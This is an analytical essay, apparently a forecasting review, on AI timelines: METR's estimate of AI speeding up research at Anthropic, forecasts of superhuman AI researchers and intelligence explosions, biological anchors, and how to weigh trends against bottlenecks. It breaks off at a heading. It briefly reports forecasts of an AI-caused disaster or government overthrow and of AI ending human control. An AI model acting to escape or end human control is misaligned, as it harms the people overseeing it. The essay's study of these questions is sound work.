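| Extend staff's reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per capabilities-index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can cause an explosion | 2027 |
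| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. But the methods are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic.

The earliest date comes from the full model, which was run with many combinations of parameters. Only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026 were kept. In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later, because the simulations had typically shown faster growth than that between May and November.

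This procedure treats METR's estimate as if it were certain, although METR considers a wide range plausible. Suppose a forecaster who trusts the old model gives a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the probability rises to only 17%. Lifland and colleagues are much more confident than that, which makes sense if they have lost some trust in the old model. But they also use that model to convert the speed-up into a date in early 2027. They looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no strong conclusion.

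The size of the change is another reason for caution. In August the AI Futures Project considered research uplift one of the measures furthest behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but in November it put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead. Some of the change may be real progress, but much of it probably comes from better measurement of a speed-up that was already under way.

The group also gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which could do all desk work, will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts this step most. He largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. METR's report is not evidence against people who expect superintelligence much later, because they often accept that AI will automate its own development and argue that progress in other fields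 will have to wait for data from outside AI research. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson sees strong evidence that full automation will arrive earlier, but the METR report only moderately raises his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. This is because an explosion depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with a fixed amount of compute.

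### Other forecasts from 2026

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. According to the newsletter thezvi, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, but it would be surprising to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. The newsletter also argues that many forecasters should have revised their dates months sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

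Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast that month, saying in a personal capacity that there was a "reasonable chance" AI would cause a disaster within six months, with very many deaths or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the six-month fear an outlier and reports that most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely to be years away. Christiano was describing a possible consequence of rapid progress and didn't give a median date for automated research.

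In *Automating AI Research*, which predates METR's report, Clark gave at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a model well behind the frontier might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

His argument relies on the view that most AI research is methodical engineering. Researchers enlarge a system, find out what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Someone only occasionally has an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Clark thinks AI can't yet produce such ideas but could advance without them, though more slowly. He cites rapid gains on several benchmarks of engineering skill. On CORE-Bench, where agents must use the code from published papers to reproduce their results, the best score rose from about 21.5%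 in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

One of Clark's own examples shows that AI agents still trailed human teams even at engineering. In PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small language models through further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams had made.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious. Some "tentative extrapolations" suggest that AI will automate AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028, and they think full automation within the next few years deserves to be taken seriously. They also estimate that if returns to research stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

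Official bodies have been less specific. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister on 30 November that AI-led development could substantially speed up progress as early as 2027. The institute said it didn't know when this would happen or how large the acceleration would be, and that much of its evidence came from AI developers.

Broader groups expect later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of its expert panel, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median forecast in July was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

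The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 did not agree on a date. Most described a similar path, from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers, but their predictions diverged after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies were. The interviewers used a broad definition of systems for automating AI research, counting any that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Today's coding agents already do that, so an early date under this definition would be weak evidence of when full automation will arrive.

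### What the dates refer to

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No slowdown, by implication | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
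| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Acceleration compounds | Within a year |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Mass-casualty disaster or overthrow of the government | None stated | "Reasonable chance" within six months |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that could build its successor without people | None stated | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Automation of AI research projects that last months | Recent trends continue | Mid-2028 |
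| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None stated | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None stated | Median October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Arrival before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Only the forecasts in the first and third rows clearly concern the same event under the same condition. One puts the chance above one half and the other puts it below, which is a much smaller disagreement than the full range of dates suggests.

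### Definitions or beliefs?

The same forecasters give different dates when the event is defined differently. The two medians from Metaculus forecasters are about four years apart. The AI Futures Project forecasts that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI will probably take much less time, because in its model, automated research quickly produces the more general system.

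Forecast dates differ by more when one forecast is about what AI can do and another is about what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives only a 50% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within another ten years. Someone who dates AGI by its effect on employment could therefore name a date a decade later than someone who dates it by capability, even if they agree about the technology.

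We can compare forecasters' beliefs by looking at their dates for the same milestone. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and the same definition of an automated coder, but their median dates were two years apart. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update gave a median of early 2031 for full automation of AI research, then moved it slightly later after more careful thought and admitted that these views weren't stable.

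Most of the difference between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel must come from beliefs about AI rather than definitions. The AI Futures Project gives top-expert-dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving more than 20 years before the panel's median, even though such AI has to match the very best people, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The panel's definition is stricter in covering every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few that are hard to automate could delay the date. That might explain several years, but it would explain two decades only if those occupations were very hard to automate, which is itself a belief about AI.

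The forecasts' conditions widen the difference further. The panel's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% only once 62.5% of the probability within those scenarios has accumulated, which happens after 2050. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, excludes scenarios in which people deliberately slow development.

Some of the disagreement may reflect when people answered. The panel responded about half a year before METR's assessment, which helped move Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier. The same shift would still leave the panel's median in the late 2040s.

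The early forecasts are also only partly independent of each other. Clark and Davidson both co-wrote the September paper by Chan and colleagues, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and the November forecasts rely heavily on METR's report about one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI, several of the early dates will all have to move later.

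## How should a trend be weighed against a bottleneck argument?

Forecasters who give early dates for an intelligence explosion have mostly extended a trend, while those who give late dates usually expect something to interrupt it. Both arguments can be sound, so a forecaster has to decide how much a reason to expect a slowdown should change the date the trend implies.

### Why trust a trend?

A trend already reflects every obstacle that researchers overcame while it lasted. The time horizon doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2's two-second tasks in 2019 and the 16 hours that METR could still measure reliably in spring 2026. In those years developers had to find far more chips and data, and they shifted from enlarging models to training them to reason. Few people in 2019 could have described how developers would do this, but a forecaster can extrapolate a trend without knowing how researchers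 will sustain it.

The facts that research is hard and chips are scarce are therefore not enough to predict a slowdown, because both were true while the horizon was doubling. A critic of the trend has to show that an obstacle is new or is growing faster than researchers' means of dealing with it.

Predicted limits have also failed to stop AI progress. The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suspected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) that a much larger version of GPT-3 would soon stop improving and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Later models went far beyond GPT-4. Yudkowsky was writing about GPT-3's exact design and the training methods of the time, and his suspicion remains untested because developers have since added reinforcement learning. But a forecaster can extend the overall trend without knowing whether companies overcame a limit or avoided it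 by changing methods.

### Why expect it to break?

A trend lasts only as long as its inputs keep growing. A company that spends $10 billion on training compute this year and triples that every year would be spending $810 billion a year in four years and $2.4 trillion a year in five. Growth in compute therefore has to slow at some point, even if research runs into no technical problems.

Full automation raises a different problem because it changes the process that produced the data. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain in 2023 and be ten billion times as powerful by 2049. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why chips would keep improving on the same schedule once machines could think thousands of times faster than human chip designers. Kurzweil replied that faster research was what would keep the trend going.

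That answer works only if chips get harder to improve exactly as fast as research speeds up. This is the borderline case in the feedback model, where r equals 1, and the old trend would not hold at any other value. A trend based on years of human research can help forecasters estimate when research will be automated, but they need a feedback model to predict what happens afterwards.

### The biological anchors debate

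In 1988, long before anyone measured time horizons, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the human brain performs about ten trillion operations per second. He extrapolated the growth of supercomputers and expected strong AI in about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec extrapolated the trend correctly but was wrong about how much computing power would be enough.

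Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) addressed one gap in that method by estimating the computation needed to train a system as well as to run it. Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90% of the probability among her biological anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These dates also depended on a demanding definition of "transformative", which meant able to speed up world economic growth about tenfold.

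Yudkowsky thought the method would fail with any anchor. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Only the first follows a smooth trend. He also thought brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from the other. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI's arrival by asking when computers could draw 20 watts.

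Yudkowsky also tested the report's assumption that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. At that rate, the computation needed would have fallen by a factor of about 50 over the 15 years to 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times the computation it used. He thought this absurd, because researchers in 2006 had no good way to turn that much extra computation into better results.

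Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He read it as a rough upper bound on the date, because by the time a company can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one. He had argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can be useful as a bound even if most of the criticisms of it are correct. Cotra had made a related point about her own model. She expected it to give too high a probability for years as close as 2025, when data or testing could still cause delays, and too low a probability for years as distant as 2075.

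Yudkowsky also complained that the 2020 report's median of about 2050 fit the writer Charles Platt's half-joking observation that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit this rule only loosely and that his own median was 40 years away. One commenter found a median of 25 years after excluding predictions for dates beyond 2100. Several forecasts made in 2026 are for one to five years ahead, so human psychology does not fix the distance at 30 years.

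### What later evidence says about the anchors

Astral Codex Ten reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3. Faster algorithmic progress, together with longer training runs, made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

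Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower. But matching an old system at a narrow task was a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where researchers had more improvements left to find. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

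If training needs to grow a trillionfold, roughly the increase Astral Codex Ten mentions, it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the date from about 2042 to about 2032. A tenfold error in the anchor moves the 2032 date by only a year. Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030.

This supports part of Yudkowsky's case. He thought nobody could graph the growth of knowledge, and his test with the methods of 2006 targeted the estimate that later proved wrong. At threefold a year, the gap over 15 years would be a factor of 14 million instead of 50. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better.

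But the new paradigm he expected to make the calculation irrelevant hasn't arrived, and more effective compute has continued to produce better models. Cotra's framework has held up better than the date she forecast with it. But nobody has built the system in question, so her threshold is as untested as Moravec's was in 2007. The corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion but can't yet be checked against an outcome. One reader who adjusted Cotra's parameters soon after the report's release also got a median of about 2030. A critic objected that a model which gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's settings mostly reflects the user's intuitions.

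### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden change

In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether AI's effects would build up gradually. Christiano expected the world economy to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 2–3%. Yudkowsky expected growth to look fairly ordinary until an AI became powerful enough to end human control. He thought regulation and slow adoption would hide much of the technology's progress until then.

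His main argument was that a smooth change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in its effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons falls by more than 99.99% after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold. If the average rises slowly from 0.9, nothing dramatic happens until it passes 1.

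Christiano accepted that AI research could accelerate itself but thought the process would start at a human pace. When AI systems overtake human researchers, they contribute about as much as the humans do, so the first doubling after that point should take about a year, not seconds. He imagined coding assistants that start out poor and gradually improve until AI doubles the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

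The reactor comparison leaves out how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations take a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation of AI research takes three months and each one is 1.001 times as productive as the last, productivity doubles in 173 years. So crossing the threshold can matter a great deal without causing a sudden jump, unless the feedback is well above the threshold or each generation is very short.

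Events so far look more like Christiano's description. Coding assistants improved over several years, and METR measured a partial speed-up at Anthropic while people still directed most of the work. But Yudkowsky allowed for weaker systems coming first. He denied that they would make the later stages gradual, and no company has reached those stages. Christiano's own test is also undecided, because the world economy has not begun anything like a four-year doubling.

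Christiano and Yudkowsky also made forecasts that could be checked. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, but missed the hardest.

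Yudkowsky had given the gold medal at least twice the probability that the other forecast did, so someone who had found the two views equally credible should now favour his by at least two to one. This update applies to their views on how fast AI would learn mathematics. The medal is only weak evidence for sudden takeoff, because steady but rapid improvement would also have led to it. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a slightly different set of problems, the same systems might have missed the gold.

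### Erdil's case for long timelines

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2025 for timelines measured in decades, with a median of about 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. His argument combined a trend with a bottleneck. Past leaps in ability came with enormous increases in training compute, and he thought developers would need several more such leaps. But compute can't keep growing at the same rate far beyond 2030, because it would take up too much of the world's money, power and chip production. Erdil also doubted that automated researchers could fill the gap, since they would need compute to test their ideas.

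METR's assessment is evidence against the last step, because the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't refute the step, since Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing and a shortage might appear only after full automation. The slowdown in compute that Erdil expects isn't due yet, so recent progress is little evidence for or against it. His milestone is also much broader than the automation of AI research, which could come years earlier even if he is right about remote work.

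### Testing a bottleneck argument

Erdil's argument is stronger than a general warning that progress can't last, because it names an input and roughly when that input will run short. A bottleneck argument should answer four questions:

- Which input or step will be the limit?
- When will it start to bind?
- How much will it slow progress?
- Why hasn't it slowed progress already?

In a debate in the comments on Karnofsky's reply, one commenter argued that developers would run short of suitable datasets and training environments before they ran short of compute. The commenter said that language models could learn from the vast amounts of text people had already written, but nobody knew what data would teach an AI to do everything a person can.

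Another commenter replied that money can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another 10% to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year, to build environments and collect examples. The first commenter answered that the most valuable data might be the hardest to create, and that language research had produced almost no new kinds of dataset in ten years.

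The warning by Chan and colleagues about internet text is a more precise version of the worry.

| Question | Data argument in the comments | Data argument in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which input? | Datasets and training environments | Text from the internet |
| When does it bind? | Some time before human-level AI | After 2028, at the current rate of progress |
| How much does it slow progress? | No estimate | No estimate |
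| Why not already? | Language models could use existing text | The existing stock is still large enough |

The older argument identified a real difficulty, but it would have been hard to disprove, and developers have since trained models on many tasks that a computer can mark. The newer argument will be tested within a few years. It is weakest on the third question, because in AI research reinforcement learning might make up for much of the missing text.

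### Testing an extrapolation

An extrapolation needs answers too:

- What drives the trend, and can it keep growing?
- How many doublings lie beyond the data?
- Does the measure still mean the same thing at the far end?

One forecast starts from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, assumes it doubles every four months, and has AI reaching one working year in mid-2028. The drivers of this growth include training compute, experiments and reinforcement learning. Compute can probably keep growing fast until 2028, but developers can't keep raising the share they use for reinforcement learning.

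The forecast extends the trend seven doublings past the last reliable measurement, about half as many as the whole record contains. At 80% reliability it has to extend the trend nine doublings, so the same growth rate gives a less trustworthy date for the more useful system.

This forecast does fairly well on the first question and acceptably on the second. It does poorly on the third, because OpenAI's agents had far shorter horizons on the company's own work than on benchmarks. Benchmark horizons could reach 2,000 hours on the predicted date without anyone being able to hand a year of research to an AI system. The answers justify more confidence that benchmark horizons will keep growing than that research will be fully automated on the date the curve gives.

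### The chance that a trend breaks

A forecaster can combine the two kinds of argument by giving the trend some chance h of breaking at each doubling. The chance that it survives n doublings is

(1 − h)^n.

What a break does to the date depends on how severe it is. Suppose that each doubling takes four months, and that after a break each takes eight. Over the seven doublings to a working year, this gives:

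| Chance of a break at each doubling | Chance of seven unbroken doublings | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 5 months |
| 10% | 48% | 9 months |
| 20% | 21% | 15 months |

If the trend has a 10% chance of breaking at each doubling, it will probably break before the horizon reaches a working year, but the average delay is only nine months. Even a break at the first doubling would add 28 months, moving the date from mid-2028 to late 2030. If a break stopped progress completely instead of slowing it, there would be a 52% chance that the horizon never reached a working year. The date could therefore be early even if the trend will probably break, and a sceptic arguing for 2045 has to explain why progress would nearly stop.

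The past record gives a rough starting value for h. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something that has never failed will continue, assuming all failure rates were equally likely at first. After 15 doublings with no lasting slowdown, the rule gives a 16/23 chance, or 70%, that the next seven will also pass without one, which matches the first row of the table. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, since people pay attention to METR's trend partly because it has lasted.

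A good bottleneck argument raises h at a particular point. How much it should raise h depends on how often people would make the same argument if no bottleneck existed. If h starts at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. If people would give a vague warning before 90% of real slowdowns, but also 30% of the time when none was coming, the warning triples the odds and raises h to 14%. If they would make a precise, well-supported argument before 60% of real slowdowns and only 6% of the time otherwise, the argument multiplies the odds by ten and raises h to 34%.

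Suppose the precise argument is about a shortage that begins in 2028, which on the four-month trend would affect the sixth and seventh doublings. With h at 5% for the first five doublings and 34% for the last two, the chance of seven unbroken doublings falls from 70% to 33%. But a break at the sixth doubling that halved the pace would delay a working-year horizon by only eight months. If full automation required a horizon of ten working years instead of one, the same break would delay it by 21 months. A late bottleneck therefore matters most in forecasts that set a high threshold for full automation or assume a slow trend.

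The calculation gives each doubling a separate risk of a slowdown but leaves out possible accelerations. METR's trend steepened around 2024, and automation could steepen it again. A forecaster who allows for unexpected bottlenecks but not for unexpected accelerations will predict dates that are too late.

### Averaging over models

A forecaster can also combine the arguments by building a model from each, but should then average the models' probabilities rather than their dates. If one model points to 2028 and the other to 2045, the average date falls in 2036, a year that may be unlikely under both. If the first gives an 80% chance of automation by 2030 and the second gives 20%, equal weights produce a 50% chance, and the combined forecast still shows that the date is likely to be either early or late.

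New results can then change the weights. Suppose the first model gave a 60% chance that time horizons would reach a month by the end of 2027, and the second gave 15%. If time horizons do reach a month by then, the first model's weight rises from 50% to 80%, because it gave that result four times the probability the second did. The combined chance of automation by 2030 rises to 68%, even if neither model changes.

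Yudkowsky doubted that averaging helps when all the methods are wrong, because combining several estimates of an irrelevant quantity and adding wide error bars doesn't make the result relevant. A reviewer of Cotra's draft thought forecasters should put what they know into a single model rather than average her date with one from, say, trends in world output. For example, someone who thinks data are the bottleneck could keep Cotra's framework and replace its rate of algorithmic progress with a rate of progress in collecting data.

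A single model makes it easier to see which assumption moves the date, but a mistake in its structure affects every version of the forecast. Cotra's average over anchors has the same problem on a smaller scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, and using only the most plausible one would hardly have changed the result. Averaging did not correct the low estimate of algorithmic progress, because the calculation for every anchor depended on it.

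Shared errors also make a group of forecasts look more reliable than it is. If k forecasts each have a typical error s, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the typical error of their average is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

If six forecasts are each typically off by two years and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by about 0.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 1.8 years, which is hardly better than a single forecast. Six dates that all depend on METR's report about Anthropic are closer to the correlated case.

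A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice within one forecast. If scarce data already slowed progress while METR was measuring it, the doubling time includes that slowdown, and the forecaster should subtract only for any further slowdown expected as the shortage gets worse. Help from AI can be counted twice in the same way. Suppose AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the four-month doubling time reflects this. A forecaster who speeds up the trend by another factor of 1.7 will expect a working-year horizon after 16 months instead of 28, which is a year too early if AI's speedup stays at 1.7.

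## How should forecasters handle wide uncertainty about the key numbers?

Trend extrapolations and bottleneck arguments both need numbers to produce a date, and nobody has measured the most important ones well. Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends on λ − β, the returns to research labour minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Published estimates of this difference range from negative to positive.

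### Why small errors matter so much

If software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, its growth rate is about 1.1 a year, and the feedback model diverges after 1 / (1.1 × (λ − β)) years. If λ is 1 and β is 0.9, that is about nine years. If λ is really 0.95, it is 18 years. If λ is 0.9, progress stays exponential and the model never diverges. If λ is 0.85, 15% below the original estimate, each doubling takes longer than the last, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

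This happens because the forecaster subtracts one uncertain number from another of nearly the same size. If λ and β each have a standard deviation of 0.21 and their errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, three times the difference itself. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they partly cancel, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces that standard deviation to 0.13. A forecaster who estimates λ and β from the same data should therefore vary them together.

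### From ranges to a distribution of dates

Forecasters can choose a distribution for each input instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value from each distribution, runs the model, and records the date of the explosion, or "never" if progress fades. After thousands of runs, the share with an explosion by a given year is the estimated chance of one by then.

With only one uncertain input, the calculation doesn't need a computer. Suppose λ − β follows a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3. An explosion happens if λ − β is above zero, which has a probability of 63%. It happens within t years if λ − β is larger than 1 / (1.1 × t).

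| Years after full automation | Chance of an explosion by then | Same chance, if one ever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 19% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% |
| 5 | 39% | 62% |
| 10 | 51% | 81% |
| 20 | 57% | 91% |
| Ever | 63% | 100% |

The median time is about nine years over all cases, but about 3.7 years among cases where an explosion happens. Either could appear in a headline as "the median forecast". The two can also respond very differently to the same change in assumptions. If the mean of λ − β falls from 0.1 to −0.05, the chance of an explosion drops to 43%, so the median over all cases changes from nine years to never. The median among cases with an explosion rises only from 3.7 to 4.9 years.

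The mean time over all cases is infinite because 37% of them never explode. Li and colleagues prove that the mean can be infinite even among the cases that do explode. In the example, the chance of waiting more than t years among these cases is roughly 1.8 / t when t is large. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely as waits of 10 to 20 years but twice as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each further doubling of the range adds that amount again, so the total grows without limit. A forecaster who averages simulated dates will still get a finite number, but it will tend to rise as they run more simulations.

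To make their forecasts useful, forecasters should give the probability that an intelligence explosion never happens, and specify whether their median date covers all cases or only those in which one occurs. They should also state any other assumptions the forecast is conditional on, such as that there is no deliberate slowdown.

A probability distribution over a model's inputs, however wide, accounts for errors in those inputs but not in the model's equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of software whose level, A, improves at a rate of A × ln A. If A starts at 3, the growth rate starts at 1.1 a year. The software becomes 6.6 times as good in one year, 1,100 times in two and more than a billion times in three, but it never becomes infinitely good. In the basic feedback model, any faster-than-exponential growth becomes infinite in a finite time. No values of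 λ and β can therefore produce the growth in this example, and a forecaster who uses only that model rules it out without considering it.

Forecasting when progress will reach a finite level avoids much of this difficulty. In the worked example, software takes a median of 4.5 years to become a thousand times as efficient, with an 80% range from 1.8 to 20 years. It reaches that level at some date in every case, provided that software can improve that far.

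### Random timing and late detection

Li and colleagues' model of randomly timed improvements, which they released as a preprint in October 2026, gives the spread of dates that chance alone would produce if λ and β were known exactly. If every improvement multiplies the software's quality by 1 + h, the average wait shrinks each time by a factor of q = (1 + h)^−(λ − β). The time until divergence is then

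w × (e₀ + q × e₁ + q² × e₂ + …),

where w is the average wait for the first improvement and each e is an independent random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Chance affects the date of the explosion but not whether one happens, which still depends only on whether λ is larger than β.

The table assumes that λ − β is 0.39 and that software initially doubles about every 4.5 months. The last two columns assume an observer who has to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5% risk of error. All times are in months.

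| Size of each improvement | Average time to explosion | 90% range | Average time to detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date is fairly predictable, and an observer gets months of warning, if progress consists of many small improvements, but if it consists of a few large ones, the date is very uncertain and the warning comes almost too late to use. Nobody knows which case is closer to reality, because the size of an "improvement" in the model doesn't correspond directly to anything researchers can measure. Real improvements also vary in size, which further widens the range of possible dates.

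The detection times are optimistic because the observer knows in advance the original pace and how strong any acceleration would be. An observer who didn't know the original pace would probably need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would be enough.

The observer also makes only one decision. Someone who ran an independent test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

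Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. Their basic model assumes that improvements are independent and never make the software worse, that λ and β stay constant, and that compute and data never run short. Most of the timing formulas were already known from other fields, including internet traffic control, so the mathematics is better established than its application to AI.

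Uncertainty about the returns to research, r, matters more than chance in this model. If r is known and improvements are twofold, 95% of explosions happen within 32 months. Li and colleagues also tried a distribution for r that matches a published 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09, with smooth progress instead of random improvements. The probability of an explosion was 74%, and the median wait when one happened was 17 months, but 15% of explosions took more than five years and 7% more than ten. Including the cases with no explosion, the median would be about 27 months.

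### Which measurement would help most?

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a forecast depends on each input. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time. Here, the starting point is the worked example.

| Change | Chance of an explosion | Median time if it happens | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3.7 years | 25% |
| Mean of λ − β is 0 | 50% | 4.5 years | 16% |
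| Standard deviation of λ − β is 0.1 | 84% | 7.6 years | 2% |
| Automation at once makes research 3 times as fast | 63% | 15 months | 50% |
| Automation at once makes research 10 times as fast | 63% | 4.5 months | 59% |

The initial jump in speed strongly affects when an explosion happens, but not whether it does. Narrowing the uncertainty about λ − β makes an explosion more likely but an early one much less likely, because an explosion would take nine years at a value of 0.1 and the early ones all come from much higher values. A forecaster who widens the range to be cautious therefore raises the chance of an explosion within three years.

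Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of changing several together. With a tenfold jump and a λ − β of 0.4, the model diverges in less than three months, which is shorter than many training runs. The length of a training run, which hardly matters in the original example, would then largely determine the date. For a fuller analysis, forecasters can vary all the inputs together and calculate how much knowing one of them would narrow the range of results.

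By that test, the most useful quantity to measure would be λ − β with the stock of chips held fixed. Better estimates of the automation date or the initial jump would not change the 37% chance of "never". To estimate λ, a company could give similar research teams the same number of chips but randomly chosen numbers of AI agents, and compare how much each team improved the software. Repeating the experiment as the software got better would show how quickly improvements become harder to find, which is β.

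If the true difference is 0.1, the company would need a standard error of about 0.06 to be 95% confident that it is above zero. That is a fifth of the uncertainty in the worked example. If the true difference is 0.4, a standard error of 0.24 would be enough. Even a crude experiment could therefore show whether the difference is above zero if its true value is far from zero.

Forecasting the date of full automation depends on a different measurement. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asks whether AI is improving faster at clean, well-specified tasks or at messy ones. He considers this one of the most important questions for predicting AI's effects on society, and knows of no evaluation that can answer it. The two kinds of task differ so much that a 20% improvement on one has no clear equivalent on the other.

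Most available evidence shows only how well AI does messy work now. Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of a real café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's agent hired two baristas and arranged an electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that simulates a month of office work, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. Companies would have to test successive models on the same messy tasks for several years to find out whether the gap is closing.

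### Broad timelines

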